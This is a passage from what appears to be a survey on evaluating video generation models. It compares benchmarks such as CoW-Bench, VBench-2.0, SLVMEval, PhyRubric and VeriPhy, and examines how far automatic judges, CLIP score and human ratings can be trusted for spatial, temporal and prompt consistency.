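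Each sub-task has five questions built from these checks. An answer scores 0 for a clear violation, 1 for partial or unclear success and 2 for clear success, so a sample can earn up to 10 points. The overall score is the average of the 18 sub-task scores, rescaled to 100. A program samples four frames evenly from the video and arranges them in order in a two-by-two grid, which the judge receives instead of the video. Image generators can also be scored if they make four pictures in order.

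### Keeping a scene and changing it

The team tested 19 models. This table shows five of them on five sub-tasks, each scored out of 10:

| Model | Output | Keep object and scene | Slow rule-guided change | Stages in order | Occlusion during motion | Maze | Overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1.5 | images | 9.23 | 8.65 | 7.14 | 8.20 | 7.26 | 85.62 |
| Kling | video | 9.10 | 5.17 | 5.53 | 9.30 | 5.30 | 73.96 |
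| Sora | video | 9.32 | 5.80 | 6.22 | 9.25 | 4.17 | 73.66 |
| SkyReels-V2 | video | 8.89 | 4.03 | 3.74 | 8.18 | 3.66 | 65.37 |
| HunyuanVideo | video | 8.62 | 3.06 | 2.94 | 6.79 | 2.08 | 54.63 |

All five are good at keeping an object and its surroundings the same, with scores less than a point apart, but their scores for slow change differ by more than five points. Sora's 5.80 for slow change consists of 1.95 out of 2 for keeping the subject and between 0.91 and 0.99 for each of the other four questions, on the direction of the change, its speed, the intermediate states and the rule itself. These results are the best evidence in the benchmark that persistence and correct change need separate scores, even though both belong to temporal coherence.

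The local edit sub-task has a similar split. HunyuanVideo scored 1.97 out of 2 for leaving the rest of the scene alone and 0.30 for making the requested edit, yet its total was 6.89 out of 10. A model that returned the starting picture unchanged could get full marks for changing little, keeping the edit out of other areas and adding nothing extra. Those 6 points alone would put it ahead of CogVideoX (5.90) and Allegro (5.79), which attempted some edits. A frozen clip is therefore easier to detect from the five separate scores than from their total.

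Qwen-Image, an image generator, came last with 17.77. It scored 7.73 on meeting many requirements, a category whose prompts average 75 words, and less than 3 on everything else. It probably worked from the text and made little use of the starting image. If so, its low spatial and temporal scores are weak evidence about how well it handles space or time.

### Separate tasks and separate scores

Although CoW-Bench controls the tasks, a model can fail one for reasons the benchmark doesn't isolate. A model that misinterprets the prompt "candle burning" will score badly on slow change, and the benchmark will record a temporal failure. This is a real risk because prompts in that sub-task average only 3.3 words and leave the model to infer the process.

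CoW-Bench also scores each video only on its own sub-task. A clip made for a spatial sub-task gets no modal or temporal score, so the results can't show whether one score stays the same when another falls. Some checks also count towards more than one kind of consistency. "Attribute binding", which requires that a colour stay with its object, is used in both modal and temporal sub-tasks, and clip C would fail it in either.

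### Four frames for a whole video

Several of the questions are about smoothness, speed and continuous paths, which are hard to judge from four still pictures. If a 120-frame clip has a glitch that lasts 10 frames, and the program takes one frame from every 30, the chance that a sampled frame shows the glitch is 10/30, or one in three. Clip D would probably pass, because its ball is further along in each picture unless the pause spans two of them.

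Two of the benchmark's examples have this problem. One is an electric fan that must keep its blades intact while it turns. If the fan has three blades, it looks the same after every third of a turn, so four pictures can't show how fast or in which direction it is turning. In the other, a sphere must go through five stages, from red to orange, green, blue and back to red, but the grid holds only four pictures.

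The grid preserves the order of frames, which makes it better than an average over them. Shuffling the frames of a house collapsing into ruins should change the score for whether the stages appear in order, but the CLIP score would stay the same. Four frames are probably enough to show a few large, lasting changes.

### Why image generators came out ahead

GPT-image-1.5, an image generator, beat Sora by 12 points overall, and another image generator came second. Sora led on only four of the 18 sub-tasks, and its lead was more than a tenth of a point only on occlusion during motion.

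The CoW-Bench team attributes this to image generators following instructions better. This fits the results, since GPT-image-1.5's largest leads over Sora are on mazes (3.09 points), slow change (2.85) and instructed changes of attribute (2.80). But the team also concludes in one place that video models follow instructions better than image models, and in another that the reverse is true for changes over time. The scores support the second conclusion.

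The format also favours image generators. An image generator can choose its four moments, such as a whole candle, two thirds of one, one third and a stub. A video model must show the whole process in one short clip, and the program then chooses the moments. Nothing checks whether the image generator's pictures could belong to one continuous event. The team noticed that image generators made abrupt transitions and sometimes reversed the order of stages. Asking image generators for 24 pictures instead of four would help show how much of their lead comes from the format.

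The team also doesn't name the judge. The published instructions address an "expert" evaluator and ask for a score and a reason for each question, which suggests a vision-language model. The team reports no comparison between the scores and human ratings. Elsewhere in the survey, it criticises benchmarks that use models such as GPT-4o or Gemini as judges, because a smooth video can get a high score while breaking the laws of motion. A judge that sees only four frames seems at least as likely to make that mistake. Large gaps, such as the one between keeping a scene and solving a maze, are probably real, but a difference of a few points between models could come from the judge.

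### VBench-2.0 and its filter

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VBench-2.0*, divide video quality quite differently. They argue that models had nearly reached the ceiling on many of the original VBench's scores, which measure whether a video looks convincing. Their new benchmark tests deeper properties under five headings, with 18 dimensions in all:

- Human fidelity covers anatomy, clothing and facial identity.
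- Controllability covers changes of position or attribute, the order of motions, interactions between people, long scene and story descriptions, and camera moves.
- Creativity covers the variety of a model's outputs and unusual combinations.
- Physics covers mechanics, changes caused by heat, the behaviour of materials, and geometric consistency between views.
- Commonsense covers the remaining two dimensions.

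None of the headings matches spatial or temporal coherence. Consistency between views (spatial coherence) comes under physics, and keeping a person's face the same (temporal coherence) comes under human fidelity.

Each dimension has its own method. For identity, a program finds the face in each frame and compares embeddings from a face-recognition network. For geometry, it matches points between frames and adjusts the spacing between those frames to the camera's speed. This adjustment is meant to keep a nearly still video from scoring better just because it has less motion.

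Other dimensions use language models in one of two ways. For complex plots, a vision-language model describes the video and a separate language model compares the description with the prompt. For simpler changes, the vision-language model answers several overlapping questions about the video. If the prompt describes a river turning from blue to brown, the questions are whether the river is mostly blue at first, whether it is mostly brown at the end, and whether its colour changes. Depending on the dimension, the video's score is the average of the answers, or the video passes only if all of them are right.

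For mechanics, Zheng and colleagues first remove videos whose opening state doesn't match the prompt. If the prompt is about a stone dropping into water, a video with no stone is left out rather than counted as a physics failure. But this means that each model is scored on a different set of videos. Suppose model X passes the filter with 90 of 100 videos and gets the physics right in 45, while model Y passes with 30 of 100 and gets it right in 21. Their physics scores are 50% and 70%, although X made more than twice as many correct videos. The share of videos that pass the filter therefore has to appear beside the score. Pothiraj and colleagues' linked questions instead count every question about a missing object as failed.

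VBench-2.0 is also useful for checking what other papers say about benchmarks. The CoW-Bench paper says that a benchmark called PhysBench uses a physics engine to judge videos and measures distances between objects in a 3D reconstruction. The work it cites is PhyGenBench, which, according to VBench-2.0, judges videos with vision-language models. The CoW-Bench paper also says that VBench checks object constancy with a vision-language judge, but VBench's closest scores, subject and background consistency, come from DINO and CLIP embeddings. These mistakes don't affect CoW-Bench's own results, but they weaken its argument that earlier benchmarks leave a gap for it to fill.

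### Telling a judge what to ignore

Another way to separate scores is to tell the judge which faults count under a different score. In *Anti-Prompt*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) add an almost invisible pattern to a photograph so that video models fail to animate it convincingly. They needed separate scores to find out how the resulting videos failed.

A vision-language judge rates each video from 1 to 5 on subject preservation, structural consistency, dynamic consistency and artifact suppression. Each criterion has an "anti-contamination rule". For subject preservation, the judge must ignore blur, flicker and changes of shape unless they make the subject unrecognisable. For structural consistency, it must ignore flicker and physical plausibility unless they show up as a change of shape. The judge sees four frames per second of video and must list up to three observations, with their times,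 before giving a score.

Under these rules, clip C would lose marks for subject preservation but not for dynamic consistency, where the judge must ignore replaced subjects. Clip B's changing box comes under structural consistency. Clip D comes under dynamic consistency, which explicitly includes changes of speed without a physical cause. Clip A would lose nothing, because the judge receives the prompt only as context.

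The scores suggest that the three kinds of consistency can change separately, at least in part. This table shows how far each score fell when the video model CogVideoX animated protected photographs instead of the originals. I2VGuard is an earlier protection method.

| Protection | Subject | Structure | Dynamics | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGuard | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.82 |
| Anti-Prompt, made for a different model | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.28 |
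| Anti-Prompt | 0.49 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 2.30 |

The artifact score fell by more than a point in the first two rows while the subject score hardly moved, but the structure and dynamics scores fell by almost the same amount in every row. The protections may damage both properties equally, or the judge may be counting the same faults in both scores. Nobody can tell which from these videos, because the patterns weren't designed to cause one kind of fault at a time. Song and colleagues also don't report a comparison with a judge that wasn't given the rules.

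Five runs on the same videos gave average scores that varied by less than 0.05, and four different judge models ranked the methods in nearly the same order. This is good evidence that the scores are repeatable, but the judges would also agree if they all confused two categories in the same way.

In the human study, 30 people compared videos on two criteria instead of four. "Consistency" mainly covered subject and structure, and "plausibility" mainly covered dynamics and artifacts. The average ranks were almost the same on both: 1.50 and 1.57 for unprotected photographs, 1.77 and 1.74 for I2VGuard, and 2.72 and 2.69 for Anti-Prompt. The study therefore supports the judge's overall ranking but provides little evidence that the four headings measure different things.

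### When "space" means gravity

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation*, asked people for three ratings named much like the three kinds of consistency. The "time score" covers whether objects move and change naturally, without jumps or teleportation. The "semantic score" covers whether the video matches the prompt. The "space score" covers whether gravity, friction, elasticity, deformation and paths of motion look natural. The space score mostly measures physical plausibility, which the CoW-Bench team places under temporal consistency.

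"Spatial" has yet another meaning in the same paper's automatic measures. Two of them compare the object and the background in neighbouring frames, which is close to how VBench measures consistency over time.

The next table shows where each scheme would put the faults in the four clips, judging by its definitions:

| Fault | CoW-Bench | VBench-2.0 | Song and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
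| A: colours swapped | modal | left to the original VBench | none | semantic |
| B: box changes shape | spatial | physics | structure | space |
| C: ball replaced | temporal | human fidelity, if it were a person | subject | time, and perhaps semantic |
| D: ball stops and restarts | temporal | physics | dynamics | space, and perhaps time |

A model may get a high "spatial" score in one paper and a low one in another without any difference in quality, because the papers can use different questions to measure it. Comparing scores across papers requires reading those questions.

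Li and colleagues told raters to treat the three aspects independently, but the results are close together:

| Model | Time (%) | Space (%) | Semantic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 34.48 | 20.69 | 31.03 |
| HunyuanVideo | 46.90 | 37.93 | 48.97 |
| Wan2.2 | 37.93 | 40.69 | 35.86 |
| PhyParam, their own model | 74.48 | 68.97 | 75.17 |

The time and semantic results differ by less than 4 points for every model and rank the models in the same order. PhyParam may really be better at everything, or its ratings may reflect the halo effect, a bias in which a rater's overall liking for a video raises all of its ratings. Telling raters to score each kind independently may not prevent this.

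Li and colleagues also report a Spearman's ρ of 0.80 between their automatic measures and human judgments. If they calculated it over the four models, it would be weak evidence for the measures, because a single swap of two neighbours in a ranking of four gives exactly 0.80.

### One number or a profile

Rakheja, Ashdhir and colleagues (2025), in *World Consistency Score*, propose merging the parts again. Their score measures whether objects continue to exist, whether their relative positions stay stable and whether events have causes, and it penalizes flicker. A regression on human ratings would set the weights of these four components so that the total matches people's preferences as closely as possible. The separate components could still be used to explain a low total.

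For the first component, a program tracks each object, calculates the fraction of frames in which the object is visible from its first appearance to the end of the clip, and averages these fractions over all objects. Suppose clip C has 60 frames, with the red ball visible for the first 20 and the green one for the last 20. If the tracker treats them as different objects, the red ball gets 20/60, the green ball gets 20/20 and the box gets 60/60, for an average of 0.78. A correct clip, in which the same ball returns, gets 40/60 for the ball and 60/60 for the box, for an average of 0.83.

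The correct clip loses points because the ball is hidden for 20 frames. Rakheja and colleagues suggest not penalizing objects that disappear behind other objects. With that change the correct clip scores 1, but so does clip C, because its red ball disappears behind the box and its green ball stays visible after it appears.

The paper proposes a score but postpones quantitative results until the score is implemented. Learned weights would depend on which videos people rated. If objects rarely vanish in those videos, the regression has little data for setting the permanence weight, and the score could penalize a later model too lightly for often losing objects. The paper also wrongly lists seven aspects for VBench-2.0, which has 18 dimensions.

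A single number has real uses. Training a model on a score requires one number to increase, and so does choosing one model from a list. The cost is visible in CoW-Bench, where three models finished within 0.3 points of one another. These are the averages for each kind of task, rescaled to 100:

| Model | Modal | Spatial | Temporal | Modal and spatial | Modal and temporal | Spatial and temporal | Overall |
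|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 59.8 | 86.4 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 73.96 |
| Seedream-4-5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 83.0 | 76.8 | 60.1 | 73.82 |
| Sora | 73.0 | 77.0 | 71.1 | 80.3 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 73.66 |

The overall scores are effectively tied. If the scores of individual samples have a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10, each overall score has a standard error of about 0.5, which is more than the gap between first and third. But Kling leads on spatial tasks by more than 9 points and trails on modal tasks by more than 11, so the choice of model should depend on whether someone needs stable geometry or accurate edits.

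The order also depends on which tasks the average includes. Without the paired tasks, Seedream-4-5 leads with 74.3, followed by Sora with 73.7 and Kling with 70.7. Even equal weights are a choice, so a benchmark should publish its separate scores to let readers apply their own weights.

An average also lets a strength make up for a failure. Seedream-4-5 scored 9.59 out of 10 on keeping landmarks fixed and 2.28 on mazes, and averaging them gives the same result as two fairly good scores would. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their camera-control score by multiplying two terms, so a zero in either makes the total zero. Another option is to report only the score for the weakest kind of consistency. By that rule Kling would score 59.8, Seedream-4-5 60.1 and Sora 67.8, putting Sora almost 8 points ahead even though it had come third of the three.

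## Tests of the measures on known defects and human ratings

A score for one kind of consistency is useful only if it falls when a video has faults of that kind, and falls further for faults that bother people more. Researchers test a measure by adding known defects to good videos or by comparing its scores with human ratings.

In a controlled degradation test, the researcher adds a known fault to a video, so there is no dispute that the original should score higher. If it doesn't, the researcher knows which fault the measure missed. But the damage may not resemble anything a video generator produces, and the test can't show how much each fault should count.

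Human ratings cover the faults that generators actually produce, usually several in one video. A measure that agrees closely with the ratings can replace viewers on similar videos, but the agreement doesn't show what the measure responds to. If sharp videos also tend to follow their prompts, a measure of sharpness will agree with ratings of prompt fidelity.

A measure can do well on one test and badly on the other. In Allen and colleagues' experiments, warping error responded strongly to artificial warps, but its correlation with people's ratings never exceeded 0.28.

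### Long videos with known damage

*SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) degrades real videos in controlled ways. The videos last 19 minutes on average and nearly three hours at most. They come from a dataset that captions each clip of a longer video, and the joined captions serve as the prompt.

For each test, the team damaged five clips of a video in one of ten respects. To test colour, for example, an image-editing model recoloured an object named in the caption. Five crowd workers then checked each pair of original and damaged video. The team kept a pair only if no worker thought the damage had failed and more workers called it clear than called it partial or weak. Of the 4,239 pairs, 2,472 remained, and these contain 3,932 videos.

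The results are pairwise accuracies, with the original always counting as the better video. For CLIP score, a program split each video into clips, took each clip's middle frame and averaged the frames' scores against the whole prompt. The team used a version of CLIP that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so the usual limit of 77 didn't apply. GPT-5, as a vision-language judge, received the prompt and the same kind of middle frames, and had to choose which video was better on the aspect that had been damaged.

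| Damage | CLIP score (%) | GPT-5 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named objects erased | 76.0 | 72.0 | 86.6 |
| Resolution halved | 72.3 | 85.8 | 91.8 |
| Background replaced | 68.6 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| Colour of an object changed | 66.2 | 84.3 | 96.8 |
| Clips removed | 57.4 | 51.3 | 84.7 |
| Brightness inverted and contrast cut | 56.4 | 90.1 | 96.5 |
| Picture mirrored, where the caption mentions left or right | 55.1 | 59.7 | 88.2 |
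| Painting or sketch filter added | 53.2 | 88.9 | 95.2 |
| Clips frozen on their middle frame | 51.7 | 35.3 | 95.9 |
| Clips moved to another place | 50.5 | 50.3 | 86.6 |

CLIP score does best when an object named in the prompt is missing. Its 76.0% for erased objects is the highest of any automatic system tested, although its 95% interval (about 68% to 84%) overlaps GPT-5's. Its 66.2% for changed colours is also better than guessing, but a changed colour is easier to detect than the swapped colours of clip A. Recolouring a red car blue can remove the only red thing in the picture, while swapping colours still leaves something in the picture to match every word of the prompt.

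The results for left and right, motion and order are too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. This is expected, because CLIP score captures relations poorly and its average over frames does not depend on their order.

The 57.4% for removed clips is only slightly better than guessing, and the formula gives little reason to expect more, because removing frames raises an average whenever those frames matched the prompt worse than the others did. If 100 frames average 0.300 and five that average 0.280 are removed, the remaining 95 average 0.301, so the video that skips part of its prompt scores higher.

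The test is also easy, because the two videos in a pair are identical apart from the damage. If the damage lowers the cosine of five frames out of 100 by 0.02, the average falls by 0.001, which is enough to identify the original. Scores for videos from different generators vary by much more than that for other reasons, so the same damage would probably go undetected in a comparison between them.

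### What the judge shares with CLIP score

GPT-5 is far better than CLIP score at detecting a changed background, colour or style, but it also misses several defects that CLIP score misses. It did no better than guessing when clips were missing or out of order, and only a little better on mirrored pictures. With frozen clips it did worse than guessing, choosing the damaged video in 64.7% of comparisons.

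Matsuda and colleagues froze each clip on its middle frame and then gave GPT-5 only middle frames, so the frozen and original versions often looked the same. That would explain a result near 50% but not 35.3%. GPT-5 may have chosen the frozen version more often because fast motion made the program find extra cuts in the original, which would have given GPT-5 more frames and blurrier ones.

Models newer than GPT-5 (August 2025) may be better at telling left from right, but no model can measure motion from one frame per clip.

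For order, by contrast, GPT-5 had the information it needed, because it received the frames in sequence. But the prompts average about 58,000 characters, and it had to match them against a long series of frames. Its accuracy on order fell as videos got longer (Spearman's ρ = −0.49), so it probably did better than guessing on the shortest ones. A judge may do much better on a five-second clip.

In Matsuda and colleagues' figures, human accuracy fell significantly with video length for five of the ten kinds of damage, compared with three for GPT-5. They nevertheless describe human accuracy as relatively stable across durations.

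The human accuracy is also slightly inflated. The workers who chose the better video had also given the ratings that decided which pairs to keep, so the filter removed many of the pairs that people found hard. For erased objects, it kept only 100 of 375 pairs.

The largest limitation is that the damage is artificial. A generator rarely pastes a landscape photograph behind a person for one scene, and a mirrored clip may contain backwards writing that reveals that it was altered. None of the ten kinds of damage tests whether a scene keeps its three-dimensional shape or whether events are physically possible.

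Matsuda and colleagues made one check on generated videos. They ranked the automatic systems by accuracy on short real clips paired with damaged copies, and again on the same clips paired with generated ones. The two rankings correlated at ρ = 0.83. This result is encouraging, but the check covers only prompt fidelity in clips a few seconds long.

### Agreement when there is a target video

Ding, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with human preferences in *Beyond Prompt Imitation*, which tests how closely a small video generator can reproduce a particular clip from a caption, some of the clip's frames or a video of its depths. Ten people looked at the target clip beside two attempts and chose the one that reproduced it better. The table shows how often each score agreed with the majority on the 122 pairs that had one, and on the 106 pairs that had a majority on motion alone.

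| Score | What it compares | Overall (%) | Motion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Each frame with the target's frame | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| CLIP | Each frame with the target's frame | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| Optical flow | The motion with the target's motion | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| Checklist | A judge's answers with the expected ones | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Subject consistency | Frames of the attempt with one another | 39.3 | 34.0 |
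| Warping error | Neighbouring frames of the attempt | 33.6 | 34.0 |

The 69.7% comes from using CLIP to compare two pictures, so CLIP's limits in matching words to pictures don't matter. It isn't a result for CLIP score, which compares a frame with a text. Each of these percentages has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so DINO's lead over CLIP isn't certain.

Choosing the attempt made with more information about the target agrees with people almost as often as the picture scores do. On the 106 pairs whose attempts came from different kinds of input, this baseline agreed with people 75.5% of the time, and Ding and colleagues' combined score agreed 82.1% of the time.

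Subject consistency and warping error did worse than guessing at predicting people's choices. Even with the margin, people usually preferred the attempt with the lower subject consistency. This is probably the frozen-clip problem again, since an attempt that copies the target's motion changes more from frame to frame. The result shows that subject consistency is a poor guide to which video people will choose, but not that it fails to detect a changing subject, because the raters judged closeness to a target.

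### Frames, answer order and leniency

The checklist in Ding and colleagues' table depends on a vision-language judge, InternVL3.5-8B, which answers questions about sampled frames. To check the judge, they asked it about the target clips, which came from commercial generators such as Kling and Sora. It wrongly answered no to about 2% of the questions about subjects and scenes, 19.8% of those about camera movement and 27.0% of those about the order of events. They dropped the questions it got wrong, but it may still make errors about the order of events in the attempts.

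A judge that compares two videos may also favour whichever comes first. Matsuda and colleagues guarded against this by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. A judge that always picks the first video then scores exactly 50%, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that guesses also scores about 50%, so the average can't distinguish guessing from always picking the first video.

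Qwen3-VL, an open model, scored between 48% and 56% on nine of the ten kinds of damage in *SLVMEval*, which fits either guessing or always picking the same position. Swapping the order of the two videos would show which. A judge that always picks the same position chooses a different video every time the order changes, a judge that guesses does so half the time, and a judge with a stable preference never does.

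Presenting each pair twice can also make the printed intervals too narrow. GPT-5's interval for order is ±4.1 points, which is what 570 independent comparisons would give, but there were only 285 pairs, and two answers about the same pair are hardly independent. If the two answers always matched, the interval would be ±5.8 points. GPT-5's result for frozen clips would still be clearly below 50%, so the conclusions about it wouldn't change.

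Judges can be too lenient towards a smooth video in which nothing happens. If the prompt says that someone switches on a lamp, a steady shot of an unlit lamp breaks no physical law, so a judge that rates only physics may give it full marks.

### Scoring with a rubric

In *PhyRubric* (November 2026), Chen, Kang and colleagues try to prevent this by writing a rubric for each prompt before anyone sees a video. Some items list what the prompt requires. Others describe a physical expectation and the visible signs that would show it was violated. Each physics item is marked "pass", "fail" or "not shown", and a video that never shows the event gets no physics score.

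Each physics item has a severity, and its failure limits the score, on a scale of 1 to 5:

- Fatal, such as one object passing through another: at most 1
- Core, an error in the main event: at most 2
- Major, a clear error outside the main event: at most 3
- Minor, such as a drifting texture: at most 4

A video with no failures scores 5. Otherwise, if c is the limit set by the worst failure and h is the number of failures that are major or worse,

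physics score = max(1, c − max(0, h − 1))

If the ball's pause in clip D counts as a core error under the rubric, c is 2 and h is 1, so the clip scores 2 out of 5. The same clip scored 9/10 on the question graph, which averages its answers. If the box also slid by itself, which is a major error, h would be 2 and the rubric score would drop to 1.

Chen and colleagues applied the rubrics to 2,433 videos from ten models. A quarter of the videos never showed the event described in the prompt. Giving those videos a physics score, as earlier methods do, raises every open model's average by 0.16 to 0.59 points. Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B would then rank second of the ten for physics, ahead of Veo 3.1, but it ranks eighth by the share of videos that were both faithful to the prompt and physically plausible, at only 6.7%.

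The team also trained an open judge, PhyRubric-Judge, on 3,600 videos that an AI agent had labelled using such rubrics. At test time the judge receives only the prompt and 16 frames. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human labels.

| Judge | Prompt fidelity | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| VideoScore2 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| VideoPhy-2 judge | 0.21 | 0.23 |
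| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| PhyRubric-Judge | 0.61 | 0.32 |

PhyRubric-Judge and Gemini 4 Argon are effectively tied on fractional scores. Gemini leads slightly on whole-number scores, but the 95% intervals for the gaps all include zero. PhyRubric-Judge had an advantage over the other judges because its training labels follow the same scoring rules as the test. *PHYPROBE* found that judges do best on the kind of ratings they were trained on.

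Even the best physics correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the human scores. Averages over many videos are much more reliable. Across the ten models, the share of videos that the judge passed on both counts correlated at 0.93 with the share that people passed, although the judge ranked Veo 3.1 above Seedance 2.5 and people did the reverse. The judge is therefore good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to assess a single clip.

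Gemini 4 Argon was too strict. It passed 3% of the videos on both counts, while people passed 14%. Its accuracy on this combined verdict was 86.5%, but a judge that failed every video would get about 86%.

When Chen and colleagues trained the judge to write its explanation before its scores, the physics correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.20. They suggest that once the judge has written its explanation, it puts nearly all its probability on one score, so the fractional scores no longer reflect its uncertainty. Adding the rubric to the judge's input raised the physics correlation to 0.37, but requires someone to write a rubric for every new prompt.

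### Checking single claims with tools

*VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) splits the prompt into claims and chooses a tool to check each one. Its planning model uses only the prompt, so the video can't influence which checks are chosen. One program tracks objects through the video, and others count them, estimate depth, read text or detect sounds. A vision-language model checks claims that no tool can measure. Each claim is marked supported, contradicted or unknown, and the video fails if any claim is contradicted.

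To check whether event A comes before event B, the system confirms that both happen, then finds when. In one recorded case, A lasted from 1.62 to 1.67 seconds and B from 2.33 to 7.96 seconds. The gap between them must exceed a quarter of the shorter event's length, about 0.01 seconds here. It is 0.66 seconds, so the system counts the order as correct. This tests order directly, which CLIP score can't do, but a vision-language model finds the events, so its mistakes affect the result.

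A separate tool can help with reading text. Xu and colleagues describe a generative model that reads the malformed sign "Stly your" as "Style your", which hides the defect. A text-recognition program returns the letters as they are, so comparing them with the prompt reveals the mistake.

The team tested the system on 149 generated clips in which a person had recorded 304 flaws:

| Method | Flaws found | Share |
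|---|---|---|
| VeriPhy | 228 | 75.0% |
| Same vision-language model, one prompt per clip | 222 | 73.0% |
| Same model, one yes/no question per claim | 164 | 53.9% |

VeriPhy clearly beats separate yes/no questions, but it found only six more flaws than a single prompt. The comparison also favours VeriPhy, because a stronger closed model re-examined the claims that the first model had passed, and its corrections account for 83 of the 228 matches. The tools alone might have found fewer flaws than the single prompt. VeriPhy does, however, record the evidence for each verdict, which a person can check.

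The physical measurements returned no result on 166 of 227 checks, most often because the system couldn't find the named object. The system was weakest at counting, where it found 18 of 37 flaws, compared with 13 of 17 flaws in order and timing. The team also used these clips for development, so the results may not carry over to other clips.

Xu and colleagues also computed CLIP score for the 149 clips. Its correlation was 0.035 with the severity of the flaws and −0.024 with their number, so it gave no useful information about either.

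On 200 other clips with human ratings of prompt fidelity, VeriPhy's scores had a Spearman's ρ of 0.465 with the ratings, against 0.327 for VideoScore2. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.005 to 0.277, so VeriPhy is probably better at ranking the clips, though perhaps by very little. VideoScore2 came within one point of the human rating more often, in 83% of cases against 76%.

A final experiment shows why a measure needs an outside test. Xu and colleagues used VeriPhy's criticisms to rewrite prompts, generated the videos again and scored both versions. According to VeriPhy, 49 of 65 implausible videos became plausible. The VideoPhy-2 judge, which wasn't used in the rewriting, gave the full set of 589 videos an average physics rating of 3.59 before and 3.58 after. Either the rewriting improved the videos in ways this rather weak judge can't detect, or it only improved their VeriPhy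 verdicts.

### How good a standard are people?

All of these agreement figures use human ratings as the correct answer, but raters make mistakes and disagree, which limits how well even a perfect measure can do. Suppose a rating is the video's true quality plus an error, and different raters' errors are independent. If two raters correlate at r, a measure that gives the true quality exactly correlates with one rater at only √r. In *TC-Bench*, two raters correlated at 0.70 on whether a change was complete, so a perfect measure would correlate with one rater at roughly √0.70 = 0.84.

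Averaging the ratings of k people raises their reliability to

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three raters this is 2.1 / 2.4 = 0.875, and the ceiling rises to about 0.94. Most measures, including all those tested in *TC-Bench*, are so far below these ceilings that noisy ratings can't be the main explanation for the gap.

Raters also need supervision. Matsuda and colleagues employed 736 crowd workers and excluded 227 for unreliable answers, based on signs such as finishing far too quickly. Workers could confirm that the damage had succeeded only after moving the video to the damaged part. A study without such controls may rely on ratings from people who skipped most of the video.

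High agreement between raters can also be misleading. In Chen and colleagues' checks, two reviewers gave the same verdict on 95.3% of the rubric items. But both started from the AI agent's verdicts and could see its evidence, and reviewers changed only 2.8% of the verdicts on prompt items and 5.6% on physics items. If each reviewer had changed a different 5% of the verdicts, they would still have agreed on 90%. The 95.3% figure is therefore weak evidence that two people working from scratch would agree.

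Only 26% of VeriPhy's 871 findings matched a flaw that the single annotator had recorded. The rest may be false alarms, or real flaws that the annotator didn't record. Every clip in the set has at least one flaw, so the test can't show how often VeriPhy would report flaws in a video that has none.

Adding raters reduces random error but not a bias they share. Raters who all prefer less motion, as people did in Allen and colleagues' tests, would agree with one another. The wording of the question can make a large difference. When Matsuda and colleagues asked people specifically whether the amount of motion suited the prompt, they chose the moving video over the frozen one 95.9% of the time.
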